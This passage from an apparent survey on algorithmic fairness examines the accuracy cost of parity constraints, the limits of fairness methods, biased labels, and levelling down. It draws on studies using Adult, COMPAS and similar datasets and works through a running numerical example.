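Any common rate between 0.20 and 0.50 gives exactly 300. At 0.50 they are all wrong acceptances in B, at 0.20 they are all wrong rejections in A, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either. No classifier that satisfies demographic parity on these people can therefore have an accuracy above 0.85. Some slack lowers the minimum in proportion, so a permitted gap of 0.10 leaves at least 200 errors and a ceiling of 0.90. For two groups of any size, the minimum number of errors is

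(size of the smaller group) × (gap in base rates − permitted gap)

A perfect predictor loses no accuracy under equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. Imperfect predictors do lose accuracy, and the flawed classifier from the example fell from 0.83 to 0.79 accuracy when it had to meet equalized odds exactly.

The 0.85 ceiling on accuracy doesn't show how much a real classifier loses under parity. In the Adult census data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, and just under a third of the people are women. The minimum error rate under demographic parity is therefore about 0.06, which puts the ceiling at about 0.94. Ordinary models on Adult reach about 0.85, so this ceiling doesn't limit them. The accuracy they lose under parity depends on which people get different decisions.

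### The cost of changing a decision

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out this loss for the best possible classifier. Let η be the true probability that a person with given features has a positive label. Accepting that person is wrong with probability 1 − η and rejecting them is wrong with probability η, so switching from the better decision to the worse one adds |2η − 1| expected errors. For plain accuracy, their result becomes

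added error rate = average over everyone of |2η − 1| × (1 if the parity condition changes the person's decision, otherwise 0)

Changing the decision for someone with a probability of 0.55 adds 0.1 errors on average, while changing it for someone with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.9. A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so each of its 300 changed decisions adds a whole error.

The separate thresholds from the first section show the same thing on a flawed classifier. They reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.28 to 0.10 by rejecting 100 more people in A and accepting 80 more in B. Of the 100, 60 were truly positive and 40 were not, a net increase of 20 errors. Of the 80, 25 were truly positive and 55 were not, a net increase of 30. The 180 changed decisions added 50 errors and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If all 180 people had been about equally likely to be positive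 or negative, accuracy would have barely changed.

It follows that the best trade-off loses no accuracy up to the level of parity that the best unconstrained classifier already reaches. Beyond that level the loss is convex, so each further reduction of the gap by the same amount loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. This is because the best rule first changes the decisions that sacrifice the least accuracy. Menon and Williamson's proof of convexity covers the difference between selection rates but not the disparate impact ratio.

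The curve is steeper when the label and the sensitive attribute follow the same features more closely. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A person's label is positive if x is above 0, and they belong to the first group if x is above t. When t is 0, the group and the label coincide, so any classifier that satisfies demographic parity is wrong about half of all people. When t is 0.5, a third of the second group is positive too, and the minimum error rate falls to about 17%. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), the paper behind the meta-algorithm in the FairGround benchmark, contains a similar theorem. Menon and Williamson stress that this loss of accuracy comes from the problem itself, so a better method cannot remove it.

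### How close existing methods come to the limit

A method can also lose more accuracy than parity requires. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the unavoidable loss from the avoidable one, using terms borrowed from the study of uncertainty. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, and the paper measures it by the best accuracy any classifier could reach under a given parity condition. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between an actual classifier's accuracy and that limit, and it comes from choices made during development.

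Estimating the limit looks hopeless at first, because it means searching every possible classifier. Wang and colleagues search over rates instead. With two classes and two groups, accuracy and all the parity conditions in their study depend only on each group's true and false positive rates. But the features limit which rates are possible. If the features contained no information about the label or the group, for example, every classifier would accept all kinds of people at the same rate. Wang and colleagues describe the possible rates with a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is more useful than another, and then run a loop:

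1. Find the most accurate set of rates that meets the parity condition.
2. Check whether a classifier using the available features could produce those rates.
3. If none could, add the restriction that the rates violate most and go back to step 1.

Each restriction lowers the estimate towards the true limit, so a loop that stops early gives a figure that is too high, apart from estimation error. After one pass, the estimated best accuracy under equalized odds was close to 1 at every slack. This is expected, because the first pass ignores what the features can reveal, and a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds. Any accuracy that a real fairness method reaches is attainable, so it gives a lower bound on the limit. The limit must lie between the two figures, and the closer they are, the more precisely it is known.

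Wang and colleagues took a model that approximated the best possible unconstrained classifier and applied exponentiated gradient and FairProjection, a post-processing method that adjusts predicted probabilities. On Adult and COMPAS, both methods produced fairness-accuracy curves close to the estimated limit. They also did well when applied to an ordinary random forest. Wang and colleagues concluded that developing more methods for these standard datasets brings diminishing returns.

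Each classifier was trained on the entire dataset and tested on data from the same people. This removes the error from having a limited sample, so the results show how the methods perform when data are plentiful. A developer with 1,000 loan records would probably end up further from the limit.

Missing data can lower the limit on accuracy. Wang and colleagues erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS. For women and African-American defendants, they raised the probability from 10% to 50% and then 70%. They replaced each missing value with the feature's most common value. As the probability rose, the best attainable accuracy under equalized odds fell, and so did the curve for exponentiated gradient. In that situation, collecting the missing values would help more than trying another fairness method.

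### What off-the-shelf methods cost

Most developers don't know the best attainable frontier, so they need a simpler baseline. Fairea, a benchmarking method from 2021, takes an unconstrained model's decisions, picks 10% of them at random and replaces them with the more common label. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everybody gets the same decision. Plotting accuracy against fairness at each step and connecting the points gives the line that a fairness method should beat.

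In the running example, where most people are negative, it is the random-rejection line from the first section. At a gap of 0.10 the line is at 0.71, and the separate thresholds, at 0.805, are well above it. Fairea sorts outcomes into five regions:

| Region | Accuracy | Parity violation |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | falls |
| Good trade-off | falls, but stays above the line | falls |
| Poor trade-off | falls below the line | falls |
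| Inverted trade-off | rises | rises |
| Lose-lose | falls | rises |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used Fairea to score 17 methods, counting variants with different targets separately. They tested the methods in eight scenarios from five datasets, with seven base models, including four neural networks, and ran nearly every combination 50 times. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 66% of the combinations of method, scenario and base model. Demographic parity improved significantly in 59% and equal opportunity in 52%, but the gap between the groups' overall error rates narrowed significantly in only 24%.

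Overall, 25% of the runs were lose-lose. Reweighing did best, with 27% of its runs win-win, 50% good trade-offs and 12% lose-lose. The worst was a post-processing method that tries to equalise a mixture of error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, with 13% of its runs win-win or good trade-offs and 68% lose-lose. Learned fair representations improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a large drop in predictive performance in 89%.

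These shares measure how often accuracy fell but give little indication of how far. With 50 runs, a tiny drop can be statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues call a drop "large" when it is large compared with the variation between runs, which may be small. Some of the lose-lose share is also due to chance, because they classified each run separately, against the average of the unconstrained runs. The runs of a method that had no effect would scatter around that average, and if accuracy and violation varied independently, about a quarter of them would land in the lose-lose region, which is too few to explain a share of 68%.

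Some failures came from scoring a method on a fairness condition it wasn't tuned for. Reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, and developers can tune it to different targets. When Chen and colleagues tuned it for demographic parity, 1.3% of its runs worsened both demographic parity and accuracy, but 22.6% worsened both the average gap in error rates and accuracy.

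Results were worst on the bank marketing data, where 87% of the customers have the same label. Giving everybody that label is right 87% of the time, so Fairea's line is nearly flat, and a method that loses even a point or two of accuracy can fall below it. Fairea also doesn't work for the gap in overall error rates. In the running example, rejecting everybody is wrong for 50% of A and 20% of B, so the end of the line that is supposed to have no gap has a larger one than the original classifier.

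Chen and colleagues found that Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for both accuracy and parity, had the best trade-off more often than any other method, but in only 30% of cases. They used standard software versions and left the three traditional learning algorithms at their default settings, so their results reflect what a developer gets from applying a method without much tuning.

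### Tuning as a route to parity

Careful tuning can reduce the loss of accuracy. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, gave two reasons why a fairer model might be just as accurate. A fairness penalty can stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, as other forms of regularisation do. Also, many models make the same number of errors but on different people, so a developer can choose the one whose errors are spread most evenly.

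They first trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and kept the most accurate one on validation data. They then trained 960 networks with adversarial debiasing, combining each of the same 96 settings with ten debiasing strengths, and kept the fairest of those that were at least as accurate as the chosen ordinary network. The next table gives the results on new data, with the demographic parity gap for the attribute where the ordinary network's gap was largest. The health data cover 171,070 patients, and the task is to predict whether an index of mortality risk is above zero.

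| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Attribute | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.688 | 0.694 | sex | 0.234 | 0.143 |
| Adult | 0.854 | 0.856 | sex | 0.184 | 0.149 |
| Bank marketing | 0.897 | 0.897 | job | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Health records | 0.860 | 0.864 | age | 0.397 | 0.389 |

Accuracy never fell, but the improvement in parity varied widely. On COMPAS the gap between racial groups shrank from 0.145 to 0.026, while on the health records the age gap barely moved. None of the gaps in the table closed completely, so the results show that parity can often be improved somewhat without losing accuracy, as one would expect from Menon and Williamson's flat stretch when the ordinary model isn't the best possible.

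The accuracy gains are weak evidence. The COMPAS test set has about 1,440 people, so a 0.6-point gain is about nine decisions. The fair models were also tuned over ten times as many settings. When Islam, Pan and Foulds kept the settings of the best ordinary model and varied only the fairness strength, no model on Adult or the bank data was both fairer and at least as accurate on the validation set. Their evidence that the fairness penalty prevents overfitting comes from COMPAS networks trained without the usual remedies, dropout and a penalty on large weights. A developer who already uses these remedies has less to gain from the fairness penalty.

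A developer can also tune a model's ordinary settings for fairness as well as accuracy, without using a fairness method. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) found that models of similar accuracy had widely different fairness scores, but the most accurate models tended to be less fair, so a search for accuracy alone drifts towards unfair settings. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reported that tuning, especially of the settings that control regularisation, found models both fairer and more accurate than methods that alter the training data. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) tested such searches on a bank's account-fraud data and three public datasets. Compared with a search for performance alone, fairness scores rose by 111% on average and predictive performance fell by 6%, with no extra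 training compute. A 6% loss is substantial in fraud detection, though the developer can choose a different balance.

Ordinary engineering choices have less predictable effects. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) applied eight common techniques, such as filling in missing values and oversampling, to random forests on five datasets. Fairness improved significantly on the German credit data but not on Adult. With 45 experiments, the study is too small to show which techniques work on which datasets.

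### Programmes with limited places

Many public programmes can't help everyone who needs it, so they rank people by risk and help the top k. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such cases, three of them from their own projects with government agencies.

In Johnson County, Kansas, a mental health team could reach 500 people at risk of returning to jail. In San José, California, housing inspectors couldn't visit all 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, and involved a hypothetical service that could help 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded.

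Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people or cases that had the outcome. When the list length is fixed, precision determines overall accuracy, because each person wrongly included displaces someone who should have been on the list. They measured fairness by the ratio of true positive rates, because the true positive rate is the chance that a person in need gets help.

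Their correction uses the group thresholds that equalise these rates and keep the list at k. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next period's, as a programme would have to in practice.

Before the correction, the more favoured group's true positive rate was between 50% (in Johnson County) and 250% (among the Salvadoran students) higher than the other group's. The correction reduced the disparities substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases. In the first Johnson County test, the average change in precision across all models was −0.0006, or less than one person on a list of 500, with a standard deviation of about four people. Picking the best model for each group did no better than adjusting a single model.

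None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. These tests compared only a handful of time periods and could have missed a small loss, so the one-point limit is more informative. The analysis of changed decisions explains why the loss can be so small. If the correction replaces 50 people on a list of 500, each with a 0.45 probability of being a correct choice, with 50 others whose probability is 0.40, the list loses 2.5 correct choices on average, or half a percentage point of precision.

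The result doesn't hold under every condition. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates, which a perfect ranking with enough places does automatically. A programme that had to equalise selection rates could lose more accuracy. The number of places may also matter. Rodolfa and colleagues report that their finding held for different list lengths, but *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) found that the loss from enforcing fairness depends strongly on the resources available, a factor earlier evaluations had ignored. Both findings can be true if the loss varies with capacity but stays small in the four programmes.

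### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

The studies so far treat accuracy as the price of parity. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that for one way of adding up unfairness the relationship runs the other way, and a more accurate score has less unfairness in total. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, so that 70% of all the people who score 0.7 are positive. It links two quantities:

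- Miscalibration compares people with the same score. It is positive if members of A are more often truly positive than members of B who scored the same.
- Imbalance compares people with the same true label. It is positive if members of A score higher on average than members of B with the same label.

Both are averages over scores or labels, with more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The identity is

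miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and label. The bracket is the share of positives who belong to A minus the share of negatives who do, and it depends only on the data.

The running example shows where the identity comes from. The original classifier becomes a calibrated score if every accepted person gets 0.75, the share of accepted people who are truly positive, and every rejected person gets 0.125.

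1. The covariance between being positive and being in A is 0.25 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.075. It measures how strongly the label and the group go together.
2. Among people with the same score, a covariance of 0.031 between label and group remains. This is the miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated, the other 0.044 is the covariance between score and group.
3. Among people with the same label, a covariance of 0.014 between score and group remains. This is the imbalance. The other 0.030 exists because A has more positives and positives score higher.
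4. Miscalibration and imbalance therefore add up to 0.075 − 0.030 = 0.045.

The 0.030 is 40% of 0.075, and 40% is the share of the label's variance that the score explains. The total unfairness is the other 60%, or 0.045. A perfect score would have a total of zero, and a useless one that gave everybody 0.35 would have the full 0.075. The impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because both kinds of unfairness can be zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

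Post-processing the example to exact equalized odds removes the imbalance, but accuracy falls and the total grows:

| | Original classifier | Exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mean squared error | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| Imbalance | 0.014 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Total | 0.045 | 0.053 |

The added miscalibration is visible in the decisions. Before the change, 80% of the people accepted from A and 64% of those accepted from B were truly positive. Afterwards, the share was still 80% in A but had fallen to 50% in B.

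Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and the bank marketing data. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features and recalibrated the scores. As the predictions improved, the total of miscalibration and imbalance fell along the line implied by the identity, while the split between them shifted and some components changed sign. Since the identity is a theorem, this experiment mainly shows that the quantities can be estimated well from datasets of ordinary size.

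In the second experiment, Elzayn and Goldin tested exponentiated gradient with five parity conditions, reweighing, three post-processing methods and a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other, and most of those that lost accuracy also raised total unfairness. Strengthening the penalty on imbalance reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. On COMPAS, penalising only the imbalance among positives raised the imbalance among negatives until it changed sign, although both fell in some of the other datasets.

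The identity adds signed quantities, so two large gaps in opposite directions can sum to nearly zero. The identity also leaves out demographic parity. A perfect score has no miscalibration and no imbalance, but it still selects 50% of A and 20% of B, and equalising those rates would cause the same 300 errors.

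## What happens when the labels themselves are biased?

The studies so far measured accuracy against recorded labels, which may contain systematic errors that differ between groups. This label bias is a particular risk when the label is somebody's judgement. A hiring dataset, for example, usually records whom managers hired, not who would have done the job well. Testing a model on held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because the held-out labels come from the same managers. A method that corrects their bias can therefore look less accurate than a model that copies it.

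### When a correct prediction counts as an error

Suppose group B in the running example really has 500 positives, as many as group A, but a biased process recorded 300 of them as negatives. A perfect predictor would accept 500 people from each group. It would make 300 errors when measured on the recorded labels, all in B, for an accuracy of 0.85. This is also the highest accuracy possible under demographic parity in the calculation of minimum errors, but here the labels are wrong in all 300 cases and the predictions are right. A model that reproduced the recorded labels exactly would have a measured accuracy of 1 and a true accuracy of 0.85.

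Label bias also distorts the parity conditions that use the label. The perfect predictor would appear to have a false positive rate of 300/800 = 0.375 in B and 0 in A, which would look like a large violation of equalized odds. Its demographic parity gap, which doesn't depend on the label, would correctly be zero.

A much smaller number of wrong labels can reverse the comparison between two classifiers. In the running example, the separate thresholds added 20 errors in A and 30 in B. Of the 80 extra people they accepted in B, 55 had negative labels. If 35 of those 55 were really positive, accepting the 80 people would correct 60 errors and add 20. Including the 20 added errors in A, the total would fall by 20, so true accuracy would rise by one percentage point. With 25 wrong labels among the 55, the two classifiers would be equally accurate. Wrong labels for people whose decisions didn't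 change don't affect the comparison.

### Adding bias on purpose

Real datasets rarely contain unbiased labels to check against, so some researchers start with labels they assume are correct and corrupt them. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) did this with artificial data, in which features and true labels were unrelated to group membership, and with COMPAS, where they treated the recorded reoffending labels as true. Because base rates differ between groups in COMPAS, they also made a version with equal base rates by leaving some people out. They then generated a second, biased label for each person, using a setting that controlled how often bias occurred.

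One study trained several classifiers on biased labels, including an unconstrained model, one trained with reweighing, and one with a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' average scores. On biased test labels, the classifiers closer to demographic parity sometimes had lower F1 scores, as in most earlier studies. On the unbiased labels, they had higher F1 scores than the unconstrained model, and the difference grew as the label bias increased. Equal base rates across groups don't guarantee this result, since a classifier that decides at random also satisfies demographic parity.

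However, the result depends on the true base rates being equal or nearly equal. When Wick and colleagues tested on COMPAS data with unequal base rates, enforcing parity lowered the F1 score even on the unbiased labels. It began to help only when the label bias was large, possibly because that bias then outweighed the other differences in the data.

They also tested selection bias, which arises when a dataset leaves out some kinds of people more often than others. They held label bias at 20% and made positive members of the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data but not in the test data. The unconstrained model became unfair to the disadvantaged group. The models trained with reweighing or the penalty overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. In both cases accuracy fell as selection bias increased.

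One method avoided the problem by computing the penalty on a separate, unlabeled set of people that had no selection bias. Its ratio of selection rates stayed close to 1 throughout. A lender's full list of applicants might be such a set, although the lender knows the outcome only for those who received loans.

### Which biases can a parity constraint undo?

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain these results mathematically. They imagine a fair world and a dataset that a biased process has distorted. In one version, the groups in the fair world have equal base rates. The aim is to use the distorted data to learn a model that would be accurate in the fair world.

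In their account, label bias changes some labels with a probability that depends only on a person's group and true label. The features stay the same, so a model's average score in each group is the same on the distorted data as in the fair world. The fair world's probabilities have the same average in each group, so a demographic parity constraint allows the model that reproduces them. The constraint also allows many worse models, such as one that accepts the right number of people from B but chooses the wrong ones.

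Selection bias changes which people are in the data, so it can also change the mix of features. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and half of each group have a degree. In both groups, 80% of people with a degree are positive and 20% of those without one are. If the dataset leaves out a random half of the positives in B, it includes 300 people from B with a degree and 450 without.

A classifier that accepts everyone with a degree would accept 50% of each group in the full population. On the dataset, it accepts 50% of A but only 40% of B. It could reach demographic parity on the dataset by also accepting one in six people in B without a degree. In the full population, that rule would accept 58% of B and 50% of A, which is the overcorrection that Wick and colleagues observed.

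Favier and colleagues showed that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias if the dataset has the right overall share of positives. In the degree example, reweighing gives people with a degree the same estimated probability of a positive label in both groups, but that probability is 0.75 instead of 0.80 because the dataset has too few positives overall.

Experiments support this theory only in part. Reweighing overcorrected in Wick and colleagues' test, which also included label bias. It also did worse than expected against selection bias in Favier and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, perhaps because they used a random forest, which may respond less to weights. Adversarial debiasing fitted the theory better, since it performed best overall under label bias and struggled under selection bias.

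A developer usually can't tell from the data alone how much correction is needed, and needs outside knowledge about how the bias arose. Some datasets do rule out this kind of label bias if the groups' true base rates are equal. For example, if nearly every man with a PhD has a positive label and nearly every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one, random changes can't have affected many men's labels, so the men's recorded base rate must be close to the true one. But in another of Favier and colleagues' small examples, 56% of men and 44% of women have positive labels, and the true base rate shared by both groups could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

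### Pupils with two sets of labels

Simulated bias follows a rule the researcher chose, which may not match real prejudice. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) therefore introduces a dataset with both biased and actual labels for the same people, which *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes in more detail. The researchers started with data on 856 high school pupils, half of them girls, including whether each had passed a final exam. They then recruited volunteers online to predict the exam results from short profiles.

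Each volunteer read profiles of eight pupils, which gave details such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the pupils and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. For their tests, Lenders and Calders changed the results of the two lowest-ranked pupils in each set of eight to a fail, and those of the two highest-ranked to a pass.

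| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pass rate | 84% | 81% |
| Pass rate in the biased labels | 76% | 58% |
| Actual passers whose biased label is a pass | 85% | 70% |

The bias depended on more than sex. Of the 184 boys who studied for less than two hours, 66 (36%) passed the exam but have a biased label of "fail", compared with 16% of the other boys. Favier and colleagues' mathematical account leaves out this pattern because it assumes that errors depend only on group and true label.

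Lenders and Calders trained four fairness methods on the biased labels and compared their predictions with the actual results. Two of them, massaging and exponentiated gradient, narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than models trained without a fairness method. Lenders calls this "window dressing" because the methods predicted a pass for more boys, but often not for the boys who had actually passed. Both methods would have looked effective if they had been tested against the biased labels.

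The most promising method was situation testing, which compares each person's label with those of similar people in both groups to look for signs of discrimination. It worked well with logistic regression, but its results depended on the base model. The meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues had acceptable accuracy but left a relatively large gap.

Defrance and colleagues used the same pupils in the ABCFair benchmark, with parents' education as a second sensitive attribute. They trained each of their ten methods at a range of strengths on the biased labels. The models showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and parity when scored on those labels, but models closer to parity were more accurate when scored on the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, so the usual way of choosing a method would have led to a poor one.

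The two studies disagree about whether parity improved accuracy on the actual results. They used different base models, and Lenders and Calders ran their methods at default settings instead of a range of strengths. Both found that performance on the biased labels poorly predicted performance on the actual results.

The high pass rate is another reason for caution. Predicting that every pupil passes would be right for 707 of the 856 pupils (83%), with no gap between groups in predicted pass rates. A method could therefore gain both accuracy and parity by predicting more passes, without getting better at telling which pupils would pass.

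The dataset is also small. Lenders and Calders tested on a tenth of the pupils at a time, so one pupil changes the measured accuracy by more than a percentage point. The dataset covers a single task, and the volunteers were not teachers making real decisions. The exam results may be biased too, since some pupils' families could afford private lessons. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

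### Job applications that differ only in age

Audit studies are another way to measure label bias. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic, such as age, so a difference in the response rate is evidence of discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier audit study in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged 29 to 31, and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

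Sariola and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks to predict callbacks. They selected the top 16% of applicants by score, to match the overall callback rate, and subtracted the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's. A positive gap means bias against older applicants.

To estimate the labels that employers without age bias would have produced, they predicted each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants for whom age seemed to matter most and gave callbacks to older applicants until both groups had the same callback rate. They applied this repair to the test labels, the training labels or both.

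Without any intervention, the random forest's gap was 0.038 on the original test labels. Sariola and colleagues then resampled the training data, deleting older applicants without callbacks until the groups had equal callback rates. The gap became −0.031, which suggests a slight bias against younger applicants. But on the repaired test labels, the gap after resampling was 0.042, about as large as it was without intervention and again against older applicants. With neural networks, the gap after resampling was 0.095 on the repaired labels.

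The gap can change this much because the labels determine which acceptances count as false positives. If a younger applicant received a callback only because of age, accepting that applicant counts as correct on the original labels but as a false positive on the repaired ones. The reverse is true for an older applicant whom employers wrongly ignored. In an invented example from the paper, correcting 40 labels raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.31, even though the classifier's decisions stay the same.

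Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 0.017 and lowered its area under the ROC curve by about one percentage point. This comparison favours the repair method because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels.

The repaired labels are estimates, because nobody knows which fictitious applicants deserved a callback. The stated aim of the repair is to correct the decisions that age affected most, yet the published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants whom being younger would have helped least. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the repair changes the labels of the wrong older applicants.

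Both kinds of model predicted callbacks poorly, with an area under the ROC curve below 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sariola and colleagues compared their repair only with resampling, so their experiment doesn't show whether reweighing, adversarial debiasing or group thresholds would look fair on the original labels and unfair on the repaired ones.

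## Who gains and who loses when the gap closes?

Studies usually report a single figure for the gap between groups, and very different changes can produce the same figure. In the running example, the true positive rate is 0.8 for the 500 qualified people in group A and 0.7 for the 200 in group B. A method can reduce the violation of equal opportunity to zero by rejecting 50 more qualified people in A, by accepting 20 more in B, or by rejecting 25 more in A and accepting 10 more in B, which makes both rates 0.75.

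A threshold can't pick out qualified people alone, so each change also affects some unqualified ones. The earlier shift to separate thresholds moved 40 unqualified people for every 60 qualified ones in A, and 55 for every 25 in B. In the same proportions, the three routes give these results:

| | Qualified accepted, A | Qualified accepted, B | Unqualified accepted, both groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
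| Original classifier | 400 | 140 | 180 | 0.830 |
| Reject more in A | 350 | 140 | 147 | 0.822 |
| Accept more in B | 400 | 160 | 224 | 0.818 |
| Meet at 0.75 | 375 | 150 | 185 | 0.820 |

Rejecting more people in group A closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, but it helps nobody in group B. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. A study that ranks methods by accuracy at a given gap would rank this one first.

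### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found an extreme form of this, in which every existing fairness method they tried lowered accuracy for both the worse-off group and the better-off one. They trained neural networks to recognise 13 attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The fairness methods included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap.

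Their explanation is that a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its error rates on those images are close to zero in both groups and a fairness penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, because the network generalises better for one group than for the other. A method that damages the network will still narrow this gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

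As a remedy, Zietlow and colleagues generated extra training images by blending a photo with similar ones that have the same label. With 10,000 real training images, this raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 24.6 points. The gain is tiny, but the change would look like a failure if methods were ranked by gap. The explanation covers only conditions that a perfect classifier satisfies, so it doesn't apply to demographic parity.

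### The argument over levelling down

According to Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, levelling down results from how developers choose a fair model. Demographic parity holds whenever a classifier accepts the same share of each group, whatever that share is, and developers pick the most accurate model that meets this condition. Changing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate model usually lowers one group's acceptance rate while raising the other's.

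A hypothetical screening system illustrates the harm. It misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Flagging more of the uncertain cases among Black patients catches more cancers, but it also leads to extra check-ups and lowers accuracy. If a gap remains when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, the system can still close it by missing more cancers in white patients, which does not help Black patients.

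Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, applying exponentiated gradient to Adult and reweighing to German Credit. In both cases the better-off group's rates fell but the other group's rose, so neither is an example of levelling down in the strict sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loss to one group that wasn't necessary for the other group's gain.

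Closing the gap requires a loss mainly when places are limited. A lender with enough money can approve 20 more qualified people in group B without rejecting anyone in group A. The mental health team in Johnson County could reach only 500 people, so adding one person would mean dropping another.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for each group's rate instead of limiting the difference between groups. With a floor of 0.75 for the true positive rate, the classifier in the running example would accept 10 more qualified people in B without changing its decisions for A, leaving a gap of 0.05. On Adult, they raised the floor for the selection rate step by step. The women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together.

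Floors typically reduce accuracy more than ordinary parity constraints that leave the same gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues plotted their frontiers on the training data because noise in the test data would have blurred the curves, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the floors would hold for new people. A higher selection rate is an improvement only if being selected is a benefit, and in medicine it can mean unnecessary treatment.

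Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering one group's outcomes is sometimes justified. It can remove an entrenched advantage, as when a college cuts funding for its most prestigious men's teams because it can't afford to fund women's sports at the same level. It can also be a form of protest. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether its marriage law was valid. Someone who values equality for its own sake needs no such reason. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness researchers rarely say which of these positions they hold.

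### Gains and losses on tabular data

On tabular data, one group usually gains. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on the Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, bank marketing and MEPS datasets. (Their first author also led the 2022 comparison that used Fairea.) Three of the methods are long established (adversarial debiasing, reweighing and equalized odds post-processing), and five are newer. Among the newer ones, FairSMOTE adds synthetic training examples to balance the groups and labels, and MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a counterfactual version.

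Eight scenarios with one sensitive attribute, each with four base models, made 32 tasks. Another 12 tasks combined two attributes. Chen and colleagues ran each method 20 times per task, with a new random split of 70% training and 30% test data each time, and tested whether each group's rates changed significantly. Eight methods on 32 tasks gave 256 cases:

| Rate | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
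|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 52.0% | 7.4% |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 50.8% | 7.4% |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 3.1% | 64.1% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 4.3% | 55.5% |

They call this a zero-sum pattern. It also appeared when two attributes divided people into four groups. The most privileged group's selection rate fell in 49% of cases, and the least privileged group's rose in 68%. The second most privileged group's rate rose about as often as it fell.

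The gains and losses didn't always match, so "zero-sum" is a little too strong. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the other group's by only 0.6. FairSMOTE also lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.6 points, but raised the other group's by 4.9. Some strict levelling down probably occurred too. Equalized odds post-processing significantly lowered the privileged group's true positive rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and significantly raised the other group's in 14, so in at least five tasks the privileged group lost without a significant gain for the other.

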